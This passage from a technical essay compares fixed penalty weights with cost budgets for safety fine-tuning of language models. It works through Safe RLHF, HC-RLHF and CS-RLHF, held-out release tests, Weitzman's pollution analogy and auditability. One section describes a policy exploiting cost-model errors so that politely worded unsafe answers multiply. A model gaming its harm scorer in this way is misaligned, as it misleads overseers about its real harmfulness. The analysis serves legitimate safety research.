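Here κ is the required improvement and w sets how much each part of the range counts. The formula adds up the improvements and leaves out any part of the range that got worse. In the example, with equal weights, the improvements total 3.1 and the deterioration totals 0.1, so the policy passes at κ = 3.

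The fall in average cost equals the improvements minus the deteriorations. Any policy that lowers the average cost by κ therefore meets the equal-weight condition, so the condition is no stricter than an ordinary budget. The proven guarantee includes a correction for deteriorations, which Chittepu and colleagues say typically approach zero towards the end of training.

Weighting by conditional value at risk (CVaR) makes more difference because it counts only the costs of the worst replies, such as the worst tenth. The example policy fails this version because the average cost of its worst tenth rose. If no deteriorations remain, that average has to fall by at least κ.

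During training, RAD samples replies, sorts their costs and compares them with the reference model's. It treats the comparison as an optimal transport problem between the two sets of costs, smoothed to give a usable gradient. Each reply then earns a bonus for every quantile of the policy's costs that its cost does not exceed. A multiplier scales the bonuses and rises while the total improvement is below κ.

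The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with κ = 10. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so Safe RLHF had a matching budget of −10. The last two columns compare each model with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of hostile prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

| | Judged safe by the cost model | HarmBench wins | HarmBench losses |
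|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 ± 5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, worst replies only (CVaR) | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96 ± 1% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The equal-weight version did no better than Safe RLHF, as the argument above suggests. The CVaR version had more safe replies than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, so a lower average cost doesn't reliably mean fewer unsafe replies. The CVaR version's gain in safe replies came with lower rewards than Safe RLHF's, while the exponential version roughly matched Safe RLHF's rewards. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's four-point lead is smaller than the variation between training runs.

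Chittepu and colleagues trained RAD's cost model only on comparisons, without safety labels to set its zero point. In the table, "safe" therefore means a cost below a zero point that wasn't set using examples labeled safe or unsafe.

### Checking the budget on held-out prompts

A policy can also appear to meet its budget by luck, because developers measure its average cost on a sample. HC-RLHF, the 2025 method by Chittepu and colleagues, limits how often this happens. It has four steps:

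1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety test set.
2. Train the policy under a stricter condition, mean cost + K · s ≤ b, where s is the standard deviation of the costs.
3. Have the trained model answer the m test prompts, score the replies, and calculate U = mean cost + t · s/√m.
4. Release the model if U ≤ b. Otherwise, return no model.

The number t comes from Student's t distribution and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence with a large sample. Suppose the costs have a standard deviation of 6. With 4,000 test prompts, as in the experiments, the margin t · s/√m is 0.12, so the measured average must be −3.12 or lower to pass a budget of −3. With 100 prompts, the margin is 0.77.

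The procedure guarantees that the probability of releasing a model whose true average cost exceeds b is at most δ, which is 10% here. This probability is over the draw of prompts, the training and the sampled replies. Training never uses the test prompts, so the test costs are an unbiased sample of the finished model's costs. The procedure releases a model only if U is at most b, so it can release one whose true average exceeds b only when U is below that average, which happens at most 10% of the time.

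The 10% applies to all runs of the procedure, including those that release nothing. Suppose 95 runs out of 100 produce a model slightly over the budget and five produce a model within it. The test could pass nine of the 95 over-budget models and all five of the others, so nine of the 14 released models would be over the budget. Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. A developer who tests ten over-budget models, each on fresh prompts, has up to a 65% chance of passing at least one.

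The formula for U is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that the minimum and maximum possible costs are known. If costs lie between −20 and 20, using this version increases the margin with 4,000 prompts from 0.12 to 0.68.

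The stricter training condition probably matters more than the test. Its constant is

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

where B is the batch size and n the number of test prompts. With B = 128 and n = 4,000, K is about 0.5, so a standard deviation of 6 makes training aim for an average three points below the budget. Safe RLHF might get much of the same benefit from a lower budget.

The standard deviation in the training condition also discourages offsetting a little. Adding a small amount of cost to one reply changes mean + K · s in proportion to

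1 + K · (c − mean)/s

When K is 0.5, this is 2 for a reply two standard deviations above the average and 0 for one two standard deviations below it. Reducing the cost of a very harmful reply therefore gets more weight, and making an extremely safe reply safer gets none.

In 30 runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a budget of 0, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the budget. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs would be only about 4%. But every model passed the safety test, so the runs provide little evidence of how well the test rejects models that exceed the budget. In a second experiment, with one run per budget, HC-RLHF met budgets of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF failed to meet −9 and −12.

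HC-RLHF showed no loss of helpfulness. On 100 new prompts, a GPT judge rated its Llama model more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. The judge rated it less harmful 46% of the time and more harmful 29% of the time. A stricter condition can't raise the best achievable reward, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from another difference in training, perhaps the algorithm that updates the policy.

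### How a met budget can still mislead

Sampling error is the easiest problem to fix, because a held-out test gives a margin of error for the final model. A developer who uses a fixed weight sets no limit on the model's average cost, but any measurement of that cost has the same sampling error. HC-RLHF's test also works for fixed-weight models, because the calculation doesn't depend on how the model was trained.

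Methods that calculate the multiplier from a sample also introduce error in the multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that this error shrinks as the numbers of prompts and replies grow, but the bound is far too loose to use. For rewards and costs as small as those in the three-answer example, it would require more than 10¹⁸ replies per prompt. The method's measured costs were much closer to their budgets than the bound suggests.

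Passing a held-out test doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within budget if the prompts change after deployment. Suppose a model's replies average −5 on easy prompts and +1 on hard ones. If a third of the prompts are hard, the average is −3, but if half are hard, it is −2, and the same model no longer meets a budget of −3. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the mix of prompts stays the same, and warn that harmful requests may become more common or that users may reword them to avoid detection.

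A model trained with a fixed weight would become more harmful on average in the same way. However, with a fixed weight, the best reply to each prompt depends only on the scores for that prompt, so the weight is still the exchange rate the developer chose, whatever the mix of prompts. By contrast, a multiplier learned on the old mix no longer matches the budget on the new one.

Third, training can exploit errors in the cost model. Even if the errors average out over ordinary replies, the policy learns to favour replies that the cost model scores too low. Suppose that in the three-answer example, a tenth of the reference model's unsafe answers use a polite wording that the cost model scores as −1 instead of 3. These polite unsafe answers make up 5% of all the reference model's replies.

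| | Coefficient | Unsafe answers | Politely worded unsafe answers | Measured average cost | True average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores, either method | 0.77 | 12.9% | – | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Error, weight stays at 0.77 | 0.77 | 31.1% | 22.0% | −1.04 | −0.16 |
| Error, budget stays at −1 | 0.75 | 31.8% | 22.0% | −1.00 | −0.12 |

The politely worded answers rise from 5% to 22% of all replies under both methods. The budget does slightly worse because the cost model's error lowers the measured average cost, which lets the multiplier fall. A false alarm would raise the multiplier instead. More test prompts would not reveal the problem, because the same faulty cost model scores the test replies.

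Real models produce replies of this kind. When researchers tested the Safe RLHF models for weaknesses, one type of successful attack produced replies that gave harmful information and then criticised it. Dai and colleagues don't report how their cost model scored these replies, but a cost model could easily give the wrong score to a reply that mixes harm with disapproval.

A second judge can help expose exploited errors, but disagreement between judges is hard to interpret. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, raising λ when choosing among complete replies clearly changed the scores from a separate cost model but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini not clearly separating helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models.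 That is plausible, but the cost model used to choose replies and the one used to score them could also share errors that GPT-4o-mini doesn't make.

Each later round of Safe RLHF uses new red-teaming prompts, labels and a new cost model to address both new kinds of prompts and errors in the cost model that the policy has exploited. Developers who use a fixed weight can update their prompts, labels and cost model in the same way.

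They can also check the final model without a cost model by having people label its replies to a fresh sample of real prompts. If 60 of 4,000 replies break a rule, the measured violation rate is 1.5%, and HC-RLHF's formula gives an upper bound of about 1.75% with 90% confidence.

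## When is a fixed coefficient the better choice?

A fixed coefficient suits a developer who always wants less harm and can't name a level at which harm becomes acceptable. A developer who has a limit can also use a fixed coefficient, by penalising only the amount by which the average cost exceeds that limit.

### A fixed penalty on the excess

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, maximises

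E[r] − λ · max(E[c] − b, 0) − β · KL

with a fixed λ. In each batch, training checks whether the average cost is above the budget b. If it is, the penalty applies at full strength. If not, the cost has no effect on the update. The developer doesn't have to choose a starting multiplier, a step size or any damping.

Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps the violation small, and the argument takes only a few lines. Leave out the KL penalty, and write R(π) for a policy's average reward and v(π) for the amount by which its average cost exceeds the budget. Let π̂ be the best policy under the penalty and π* the best policy within the budget, so v(π*) = 0. Since π̂ does at least as well as π* on the penalised objective,

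R(π̂) − λ · v(π̂) ≥ R(π*)

and therefore

v(π̂) ≤ (R(π̂) − R(π*)) / λ

If rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, the two average rewards differ by at most 2R_max. The violation is then at most ε whenever λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

Pandit and colleagues give the condition as λ ≥ R_max/ε, which is half as large. Their proof assumes that π* has an average reward of at least zero, which may not hold. Suppose a harmless reply has a reward of −1 and a cost of 0, a harmful reply has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the budget is 0. For ε = 0.6, their condition allows λ = 1.67. Always giving the harmful reply then scores 1 − 1.67 = −0.67, which is better than the −1 for always giving the harmless one. This exceeds the budget by 1, although the condition is meant to limit the violation to 0.6.

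With either constant, the bound depends on the scale of the rewards. If a new reward model doubles every score, the developer has to double λ to keep the same guarantee. The bound is also weak at practical settings. Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20 with costs between 0 and 1. If the limit is 0.5, no policy can exceed it by more than 0.5, so the corrected bound is informative only if R_max is below 5. They report using a moderate λ and no information about R_max, so their experiments support their results more than the theorem does.

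*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows a stronger result for training that can choose among all policies. In that case, a rectified penalty has exactly the same solutions as the constrained problem once λ is at least the matching multiplier λ*. In the three-answer example with a budget of −1, λ* is 0.77, so a rectified penalty with λ = 2 gives the policy with 26% refusals, whereas a plain penalty weight of 2 gives 83%. The developer only needs a coefficient that is high enough, which is much easier to find than the exact value.

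The rectified penalty solves even the cosine problem, which no plain weight can. For a limit of 0.6, the objective is to minimise cos x + λ · max(sin x − 0.6, 0). Up to x = 0.64 there is no penalty, and the cosine falls to 0.8. Beyond that point the function is concave, so its lowest value there is either 0.8 at x = 0.64 or 0.4λ at x = π/2. The minimum is therefore at x = 0.64 for any λ above 2. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their case against fixed coefficients.

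A rectified penalty is closely related to a capped multiplier. If the multiplier can take any value from 0 to λ, the largest penalty it can impose on a policy is λ times the excess, or zero if there is no excess. With either method, the average cost can therefore exceed the budget if λ is too small. With λ = 1, a rectified penalty is too weak for the doubled rewards in the earlier example, and the average cost settles at −0.45 instead of −1.

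### Why a large coefficient can still do damage

Raising λ further above λ* changes nothing in theory, but in practice the penalty switches on and off as the average cost crosses the limit. If every batch measured the average exactly, a policy with λ* = 0.77 and λ = 20 would stay at the limit with the penalty on for about 4% of updates. Real batches are noisy, so the penalty also comes on when the true average is below the limit, which pushes the cost lower than the budget requires. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a different method for safe reinforcement learning, warns that large coefficients can make gradients noisier and policies too cautious.

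When Pandit and colleagues set λ between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. At λ = 30, every reply scored as safe, but many scored much lower for helpfulness. They chose λ by trying several values and acknowledge that the right one depends on the task, so their method still needs some tuning, though less.

The result at λ = 30 is odd if the limit was 0.5, since a policy whose replies all cost less than that should incur no penalty. The list of training settings may explain it, because the limits given there are −0.4 and −0.5. Costs between 0 and 1 can't average less than 0, so with these limits the penalty would always apply, and CS-RLHF would amount to a plain penalty weight. The minus signs may just reflect how the limit is entered in the code. If they are literal, the experiments compare Safe RLHF with a plain weight of 20.

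### How much of the gain comes from the new cost model?

CS-RLHF changes both the training objective and the cost model, and Pandit and colleagues tested all four combinations. The table shows how people judged replies to prompts from their own test set and to the 200 prompts in JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content.

| Cost model | Objective | Own prompts: safe | Own prompts: safe and helpful | JailbreakBench: safe | JailbreakBench: safe and helpful |
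|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

On the paper's own prompts, changing only the objective added 6.3 points of safety, and changing only the cost model added 11.3. Changing both added 29.6, far more than the two separate gains combined, so the cost model's share of the gain depends on which change is counted first. Averaged over both orders, the cost model contributes about 17 points and the objective about 12. On JailbreakBench, the cost model contributes 19 points and the objective 15.5. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, ranked the four combinations of objective and cost model in the same order.

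The rectified penalty seems to help, but the comparison may have been unfair to the moving multiplier. The new cost model's scores run from 0 to 1, a much narrower range than Safe RLHF's. A multiplier that starts near 1 and uses Safe RLHF's step size would be weak on that scale for much of a short run, while the fixed coefficient was 20 from the start. Retuning the multiplier for the new costs might have narrowed the gap. The test also had no run with an ordinary penalty weight, so it can't show whether penalising only the excess cost was better than penalising all of it.

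Pandit and colleagues also had people compare CS-RLHF's replies with those of other models on 1,172 prompts from their test data. SACPO is Wachi and colleagues' two-stage method, and P-SACPO is the version that averages two models' parameters.

| Opponent | Helpfulness: wins, losses, ties | Harmlessness: wins, losses, ties |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 602, 503, 67 | 677, 455, 40 |
| SACPO | 695, 461, 16 | 554, 509, 109 |
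| P-SACPO | 432, 258, 482 | 127, 97, 948 |

CS-RLHF won 54% of the comparisons with Safe RLHF on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting a tie as half a win. The paper's abstract rounds both figures up to about 60%. CS-RLHF's harmlessness lead over SACPO, which also trains with a fixed coefficient, is small enough to be chance. These results support the view that a fixed coefficient can compete with a moving one, but they provide little evidence about which kind of fixed coefficient is best.

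### Harm below the limit

With a fixed coefficient, lowering the average cost always improves the training objective. With a budget, further reductions don't improve it once the average is within the limit, so training allows harm up to that limit if doing so raises the reward. A model trained with a budget of 2% violations may therefore stay at 2%, even if reaching 0.5% would barely reduce helpfulness.

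The difference matters most when safety becomes easier to achieve. Suppose a developer improves the reference model in the three-answer example, so that the probability of an unsafe answer falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the probability of a partial answer rises from 0.3 to 0.6, and the probability of a refusal stays at 0.2.

| | Coefficient | Unsafe answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
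| Old reference model, either method | 0.77 | 12.9% | 61.4% | 25.7% | −1.00 |
| Safer reference model, weight 0.77 | 0.77 | 3.4% | 79.9% | 16.8% | −1.20 |
| Safer reference model, budget −1 | 0.62 | 6.3% | 81.2% | 12.5% | −1.00 |

With the fixed weight, the improvement lowers the average cost. With the budget, the multiplier falls until the average cost is back at −1, and the policy gives nearly twice as many unsafe answers as it does with the fixed weight. The budget also produces fewer refusals, so which result is better depends on whether the developer still cares about harm below the limit.

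Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, make a related objection to rectified penalties. Their example is a robot that has to get past a pond. A penalty that starts only when the robot breaks its limit gives it no reason to keep a safe distance beforehand. But a constant reward for caution can make the robot so careful that it never reaches its goal. They therefore let the reward for caution fade. If x is the average cost minus the limit, their penalty below the limit is

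α · (exp(x/α) − 1)

which has a slope of exp(x/α). With α = 1, the incentive to reduce the cost has 37% of its full strength one point below the limit and 5% three points below.

Hazra and colleagues state that a coefficient of at least λ* also gives a solution to the constrained problem. That can't be exactly right for a coefficient larger than λ*. Just below the limit, the incentive is nearly at full strength, so it outweighs the reward for using the last of the allowance, and the policy settles some way below the limit. This is an advantage for a developer who wants a safety margin.

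Supporters of budgets have two simple replies. One is to tighten the limit. In the example above, a budget of −1.20 would give the same policy as the weight, but the developer would have to know that the safer reference model makes −1.20 affordable, and revise the number after each improvement. The other reply is to add a weight to the budget:

maximise E[r − ν₀c] − β · KL, subject to E[c] ≤ b

The total coefficient on the cost is now ν₀ + λ, so it never falls below ν₀. With ν₀ = 0.77 and b = −1, the safer reference model brings the average cost to −1.20, and λ drops to zero. If a new reward model doubles the rewards for the old reference model instead, λ rises to 0.50 and keeps the average cost at −1.

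Designers of agents with resource limits already combine such terms. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) distinguishes rewards that push an agent to use less before it reaches its budget from those that penalise it only for exceeding it. For harmful replies, though, a penalty below the limit brings back the incentive to refuse needlessly. A developer should use one only if the cost model can distinguish a safer answer from an unhelpful refusal.

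### Preferences and requirements

Ramirez and colleagues, the strongest advocates of constraints, say that a developer should first decide whether a quantity is a requirement or a preference. A requirement is non-negotiable and has a meaningful threshold, such as a memory limit for a model that has to run on a phone. A preference is something to discourage or trade off against other goals. For preferences, and for proxy measures with no clear threshold, they accept that a penalty may fit better, because a constraint would draw too sharp a line between acceptable and unacceptable values.

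By that test, some of the budgets in preference fine-tuning look more like preferences than requirements. Ramirez and colleagues cite Safe RLHF as an example of constrained training, but its limit of −3 applies to a learned proxy and doesn't mark any obvious threshold. A rule against giving instructions for making a nerve agent is a much better candidate for a requirement.

A stated budget can still be, in effect, only a preference. One of the rewards for budget-aware agents has a learned penalty that rises the more often the agent exceeds its budget, but the penalty is capped so that a success over budget never scores below a failure within budget. A strict requirement would need the opposite ranking.

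Ramirez and colleagues also concede that fixed weights have practical advantages. A single loss works with standard optimisers and training schedules, and moderate tuning often gives an acceptable tradeoff. The developer also avoids the oscillation and extra settings that constrained training can bring. They reply that an acceptable tradeoff is not the same as meeting a requirement, and that the difficulties of constrained training are a reason to develop better constrained methods. This reply doesn't apply when the developer has only a preference, because there is no requirement to meet.

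Research outside language models supports the practical concerns. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes ordinary and damped multiplier updates as sensitive to their parameters and in need of retuning for each environment, though the paper promotes a replacement, which is a reason to stress the problem. *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025) compared a fixed λ with one that rose when few candidate solutions met the constraints. The fixed λ did as well or better on a mathematical test function and a route-planning task. The paper attributes this to the moving λ reacting to noise in early estimates of the constraints. A language model's early costs are noisy too, but these experiments searched for a single good solution and ran each method only four times.

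### An analogy from pollution control

Economists have long studied a similar choice, in which a regulator can either tax each tonne of pollution or limit the number of tonnes. The tax resembles a penalty weight, and the limit a cost budget. The textbook chapter *Alternatives in Pollution Control* explains that polluters facing a tax cut emissions until the benefit of emitting one more unit equals the tax. Training responds to a penalty weight in much the same way.

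If the regulator knows everything, each pollution tax has an equivalent limit on pollution. Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked what happens when the regulator is unsure how much it will cost to cut pollution. He also noted that without the usual convexity assumptions, there may be no price that produces a given quantity, as the cosine example illustrates.

Weitzman's result is the expected advantage of a fixed price over a fixed limit:

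Δ ≈ σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C is the expense of cutting pollution (not the harm score c), and C″ is how quickly the expense of each further cut rises. B is the benefit of cleaner air. B″ is negative because each further cut does less good than the one before. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error in estimating the expense of the next cut.

The formula comes from comparing the two policies once the true cost is known. Suppose cutting one more unit of pollution costs θ more than expected. Firms under a limit still make the planned cut, while firms under a price cut θ/C″ less. Avoiding those expensive cuts gains θ²/(2C″), but each extra unit of pollution above the planned level does more damage, which loses |B″| · θ²/(2C″²). The same calculation applies if cutting is cheaper than expected. Averaging over the possible errors replaces θ² with σ² and gives the formula.

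A fixed price is therefore better when C″ is larger than |B″|. If every tonne does about the same damage, the regulator can set the price equal to that damage and let firms respond according to their actual costs. A fixed limit is better when damage rises steeply near some level, such as Weitzman's example of the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. He also thought that prices could go badly wrong more often than limits, because when each further cut costs almost the same as the last, a small error in the price causes a large error in the amount of pollution.

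In fine-tuning, the goal is to reduce the average harm score, or cost, and C is the reward given up to do so, including any increase in the KL penalty. The reward given up per unit of further reduction is the matching multiplier λ*. As shown earlier, the average cost falls at a rate of (variance of the cost)/β per point added to the multiplier, so C″, the rate at which λ* rises as the average cost falls, is β divided by that variance. In the three-answer example with a budget of −1, C″ is 1/3.1, or about 0.32.

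Suppose the developer's estimate of the multiplier is typically off by 0.2, so σ² is 0.04. If B″ is −0.1, the fixed weight is better by about 0.04 points of reward. If B″ is −1, the budget is better by about 0.13 points. The developer's uncertainty about the damage doesn't affect the comparison unless it is connected with the expense.

Such a connection seems plausible because, as a model gets better at chemistry, withholding a chemistry answer gives up more helpfulness, and an unsafe answer could also do more damage. Weitzman showed that this positive correlation favours limits, because a fixed price allows more harm when the harm is worse.

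The analogy has an important weakness, because Weitzman assumed that the regulator cannot change its decision for some time. He wrote that the choice matters little if the regulator can keep adjusting. A developer can adjust by measuring a trained model's harm before release and training again with a different weight. The formula therefore applies best when a developer reuses the same weight or budget for a series of models.

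A developer can also combine a fixed weight with a cost budget. Weitzman (2018) noted in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that a price combined with limits on quantity can do better than either alone, since each is a special case of the combination. This supports using both, though the developer then has two numbers to set.

### What developers would have to measure

To use Weitzman's formula for more than an analogy, a developer would need several measurements:

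- **The helpfulness lost for each further reduction in harm.** Training the same model with several weights would show how quickly this loss grows, which gives C″.
- **How much that loss varies between models.** Repeating the exercise on successive versions, with new data and reward models, would give σ². A single model can't show it.
- **How damage outside the laboratory grows with the harm score.** This gives B″, and it has to be in the same units as helpfulness.
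- **Whether damage and lost helpfulness rise together.** If they do, the case for a limit is stronger than the basic formula suggests.

Measuring the first two takes only computing time and careful evaluation. The damage is much harder to measure, because a cost model's scores don't show what people do with the replies. For minor harms such as rude replies, total damage probably grows in proportion to their number, which favours a fixed weight. If people would stop trusting the model once failures reached a certain rate, damage could rise more steeply, which favours a limit. For dangerous instructions, the first leaked answer might do most of the damage, since people can copy it. Each later leak would then do less damage than the one before. Weitzman assumed the reverse, so his formula wouldn't apply.

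## Which setting is easier to understand and challenge?

A limit on how often a model breaks a stated rule is the easiest setting for outsiders to understand and challenge. A budget on a learned cost score is much harder to interpret, though an auditor who has the cost model can check whether the policy stays within the budget. A penalty weight on its own gives an outsider no standard to hold the model to.

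### The accountability argument

Ramirez and colleagues argue that fixed weights weaken accountability. A stated limit is a true-or-false claim about the model, so people can check, report and contest it. Relaxing the limit also visibly changes the problem. A developer who uses a penalty weight can allow more harm by lowering it, which looks like ordinary tuning. In one of their examples, a classifier must have no fairness gap between groups, but its developers accept a small gap in exchange for accuracy and report only the accuracy.

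This is a good argument for stating a limit, but not for using a multiplier that changes during training. A developer could promise a limit, train with a fixed weight and then test the finished model against that limit.

The argument also depends on someone outside the development team seeing the limit. Dai and colleagues call their budget a hyperparameter and list it in an appendix table of training settings. The table shows the budget moving from 0 to −3 after the first round, with no explanation. If a company kept such a table private and later moved the budget from −3 to −2, the public would be no more likely to notice than if the company had lowered a weight. The limit might still help inside the company, because an engineer who relaxes it is openly allowing a higher cost.

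A developer can also relax a budget without changing the number, either by switching to a cost model that assigns lower costs to the same responses, as in the earlier examples of rescaled costs, or by using an easier set of prompts.

### Three statements and three readers

Suppose a company publishes one of three statements about how it trained or tested a chatbot. The table shows what a policy officer, an auditor and an affected user could learn from each.

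| Statement | Policy officer | Auditor | Affected user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weight 2" | The company gives up two points of reward to avoid one point of cost | Can confirm the setting in the training code, but has no target for the model's behaviour | Learns nothing about the replies they will get |
| "Average cost at most −3" | A limit exists, but its strictness depends on the cost model | Can test it with the company's cost model and prompts | Can't use a bad reply as proof of a breach, because safer replies may offset it |
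| "At most 1% of responses to this prompt set break this rule" | Can judge whether one violation in 100 is acceptable | Can test it by having people label responses, without the cost model | Can point to a reply that broke the rule, and ask whether the prompt set covers requests like theirs |

The policy officer can compare companies by their violation rates, provided both use the same rule and the same prompts, but not by either of the first two statements. A weight of 1 at another company could be stricter than a weight of 2 at this one if the other company's cost model gives larger scores.

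If the auditor tests the 1% claim on 1,000 responses and the true violation rate is exactly 1%, there is only about a 3% chance of finding four or fewer violations, so a count that low is good evidence for the company's claim. There is about a 5% chance of finding 16 or more, so a count that high is good evidence against it. A count from 5 to 15 (0.5% to 1.5%) is inconclusive, and someone has to decide whether to accept the claim. With 10,000 responses, the inconclusive range narrows to roughly 0.84% to 1.17%.

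Labelling errors can be a bigger problem than sampling error. If the true violation rate is 0.5% and raters catch every violation but wrongly flag 2% of acceptable responses, the measured rate is about 2.5%, and a model well within a 1% limit appears to break it. Dai and colleagues accepted a batch of labels if it agreed with at least 90% of the research team's judgments on a sample. That may be good enough for training a cost model, but it is far too loose for testing a 1% limit. A second review of every flagged response would remove many of the false alarms, and it would take little work because raters flag few responses.

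A user who gets one bad reply can't use it to disprove the 1% claim, since the claim allows some violations. The user could still argue that the rule is wrong or that the prompt set leaves out people like them. But all three statements concern harm, so a fireworks technician whose reasonable question is refused can't use any of them to challenge the refusal. The technician would need a published limit on needless refusals.

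The 1% statement describes the finished model, so it can be true however the company trained the model. If the company trains with an indicator cost, it can set its budget to 1%. Girgis and colleagues chose indicator costs partly because they wanted limits that people could set intuitively.

### Why −3 is not a probability of harm

The cost model's formula converts a cost of −3 into a 4.7% chance that a rater would rank the response as more harmful than a borderline one. This is not the probability that someone will act on the response or get hurt.

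The 4.7% also applies to a single response, whereas the budget applies to the average cost across responses. If every response has a cost of −3, the average predicted probability is 4.7%. If half have a cost of −9 and half have a cost of +3, the average cost is still −3, but the average predicted probability is 48%.

Even for a single response, the figure's accuracy depends on the cost model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the responses to which it assigns a 4.7% probability, about 4.7% rank as more harmful than the borderline. Dai and colleagues report how often their cost model ranks and classifies responses correctly, but a model can do well on both tests and still give probabilities that are too extreme. After the first round, they also added a penalty on large scores, which pulls costs towards zero and changes the predicted probabilities.

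### What a budget leaves out

A reader can't tell from a budget of −3 what counts as harm. Safe RLHF uses 14 harm categories from an earlier dataset, ranging from terrorism and child abuse to lying. They include "Controversial Topics, Politics", which the guidelines define as discussions on divisive topics or political ideologies. Read literally, that definition could cover a fair summary of a debate about abortion. The harmlessness rankings compared only responses to the same prompt, so nobody compared the severity of a political answer with that of instructions for a terrorist attack.

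People who disagree with Dai and colleagues about harm may also have had little influence on the labels. The researchers worked with a local annotation company and kept 70 of about 200 annotators. Each had to be proficient in English and match at least 90% of the research team's answers on a test. Such a test removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones who judge harm differently. The researchers noted a similar risk in their later quality checks, writing that demanding complete agreement could add the research team's own biases.

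The choice of prompts matters just as much. At the start of each round, Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of four kinds:

- prompts unrelated to safety
- safety prompts that the model already handled well
- safety prompts that it still handled badly
- prompts from red-teaming, after the first round

The researchers built their own evaluation set because they knew of none that covered both helpfulness and safety, so the fall in harmful responses they report depends partly on which prompts they chose. Training covered only single exchanges, so a model that meets the budget may still give dangerous instructions to a user who draws them out over several messages.

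A penalty weight leaves out the same information. Outsiders can recover much of it in this case because Dai and colleagues released their data and training code for all three rounds, which does far more for accountability than publishing the number −3.

### The multiplier as a published price

A developer who sets a budget could also publish the final multiplier, λ. If training has reached the best policy, λ is the number of points of reward lost per point of cost when the limit is tightened slightly.

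In the three-answer example with a budget of −1, the multiplier is 0.77. Tightening the budget to −1.1 lowers the best achievable reward, net of the KL penalty, by about 0.08 points. About 0.05 of this is lost reward, and the other 0.03 is a larger KL penalty, which measures drift from the reference model rather than lost helpfulness. A developer who published 0.77 as the helpfulness lost per unit of tightening would therefore overstate the loss by about half.

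The units are an even bigger obstacle. When the rewards in that example doubled, the multiplier for the same budget rose from 0.77 to 1.27, although nobody's preferences had changed. An indicator cost solves half of the problem by measuring violations as a rate. With a multiplier of 4, cutting that rate by one percentage point lowers the reward by about 0.04 points, but the public still doesn't know what a point of reward is worth. The Bradley–Terry formula offers a rough translation: if every reply lost 0.04 points, raters would prefer the old replies about 51% of the time. A small average loss could still be a large loss for a few users.

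The multiplier is even harder to interpret in Safe RLHF, where it also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty, and in Constrained GRPO, where it also changes the weight on the reward.

Describing the model's behaviour avoids these problems. In the three-answer example, tightening the budget from −1 to −1.1 reduces unsafe answers from 12.9% to 11.2% of replies and raises refusals from 25.7% to 27.5%. A policy officer can form an opinion about this change without knowing anything about reward models.

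Publishing the coefficient that results from training with a budget also removes much of the difference between the two methods. A developer who uses a fixed weight can measure the average cost after training, so developers using either method can publish both a coefficient and an average cost. They differ only in which number they committed to beforehand.

### The case for publishing a curve instead

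A precise limit can make a policy seem better justified than it is. "At most 1%" sounds as if someone has worked out that 1% is safe, when the company may have chosen it because the model already met it. A public limit also gives the company a reason to prefer rules and prompts that its model passes easily. And when a harm has no natural threshold, a model at 0.9% passes and one at 1.1% fails, even though the difference between them may matter little.

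A company could instead publish a tradeoff curve, which shows the violation rate and the refusal rate of several candidate models. In the three-answer example, moving from a weight of 0.77 to a weight of 1 cuts unsafe answers from 12.9% to 4.7% and raises refusals from 25.7% to 38.1%. Readers can then ask whether eight fewer unsafe answers in every 100 are worth 12 more refusals. They would not think to ask this if they saw only a weight of 0.77 or a budget of −1.

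But a curve doesn't commit the company to anything, because the company's next model can fall anywhere on it. The curve also depends on the same categories, raters and prompts as a budget, and producing one takes several trained models, although averaging the parameters of two models can reduce the training required. A company can use both, since a curve is probably better for deciding where the limit should be, and a limit is better for holding the company to that decision.

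### What developers and regulators ask for now

None of the main disclosure practices for language models appears to require a developer to publish a penalty weight or a cost budget.

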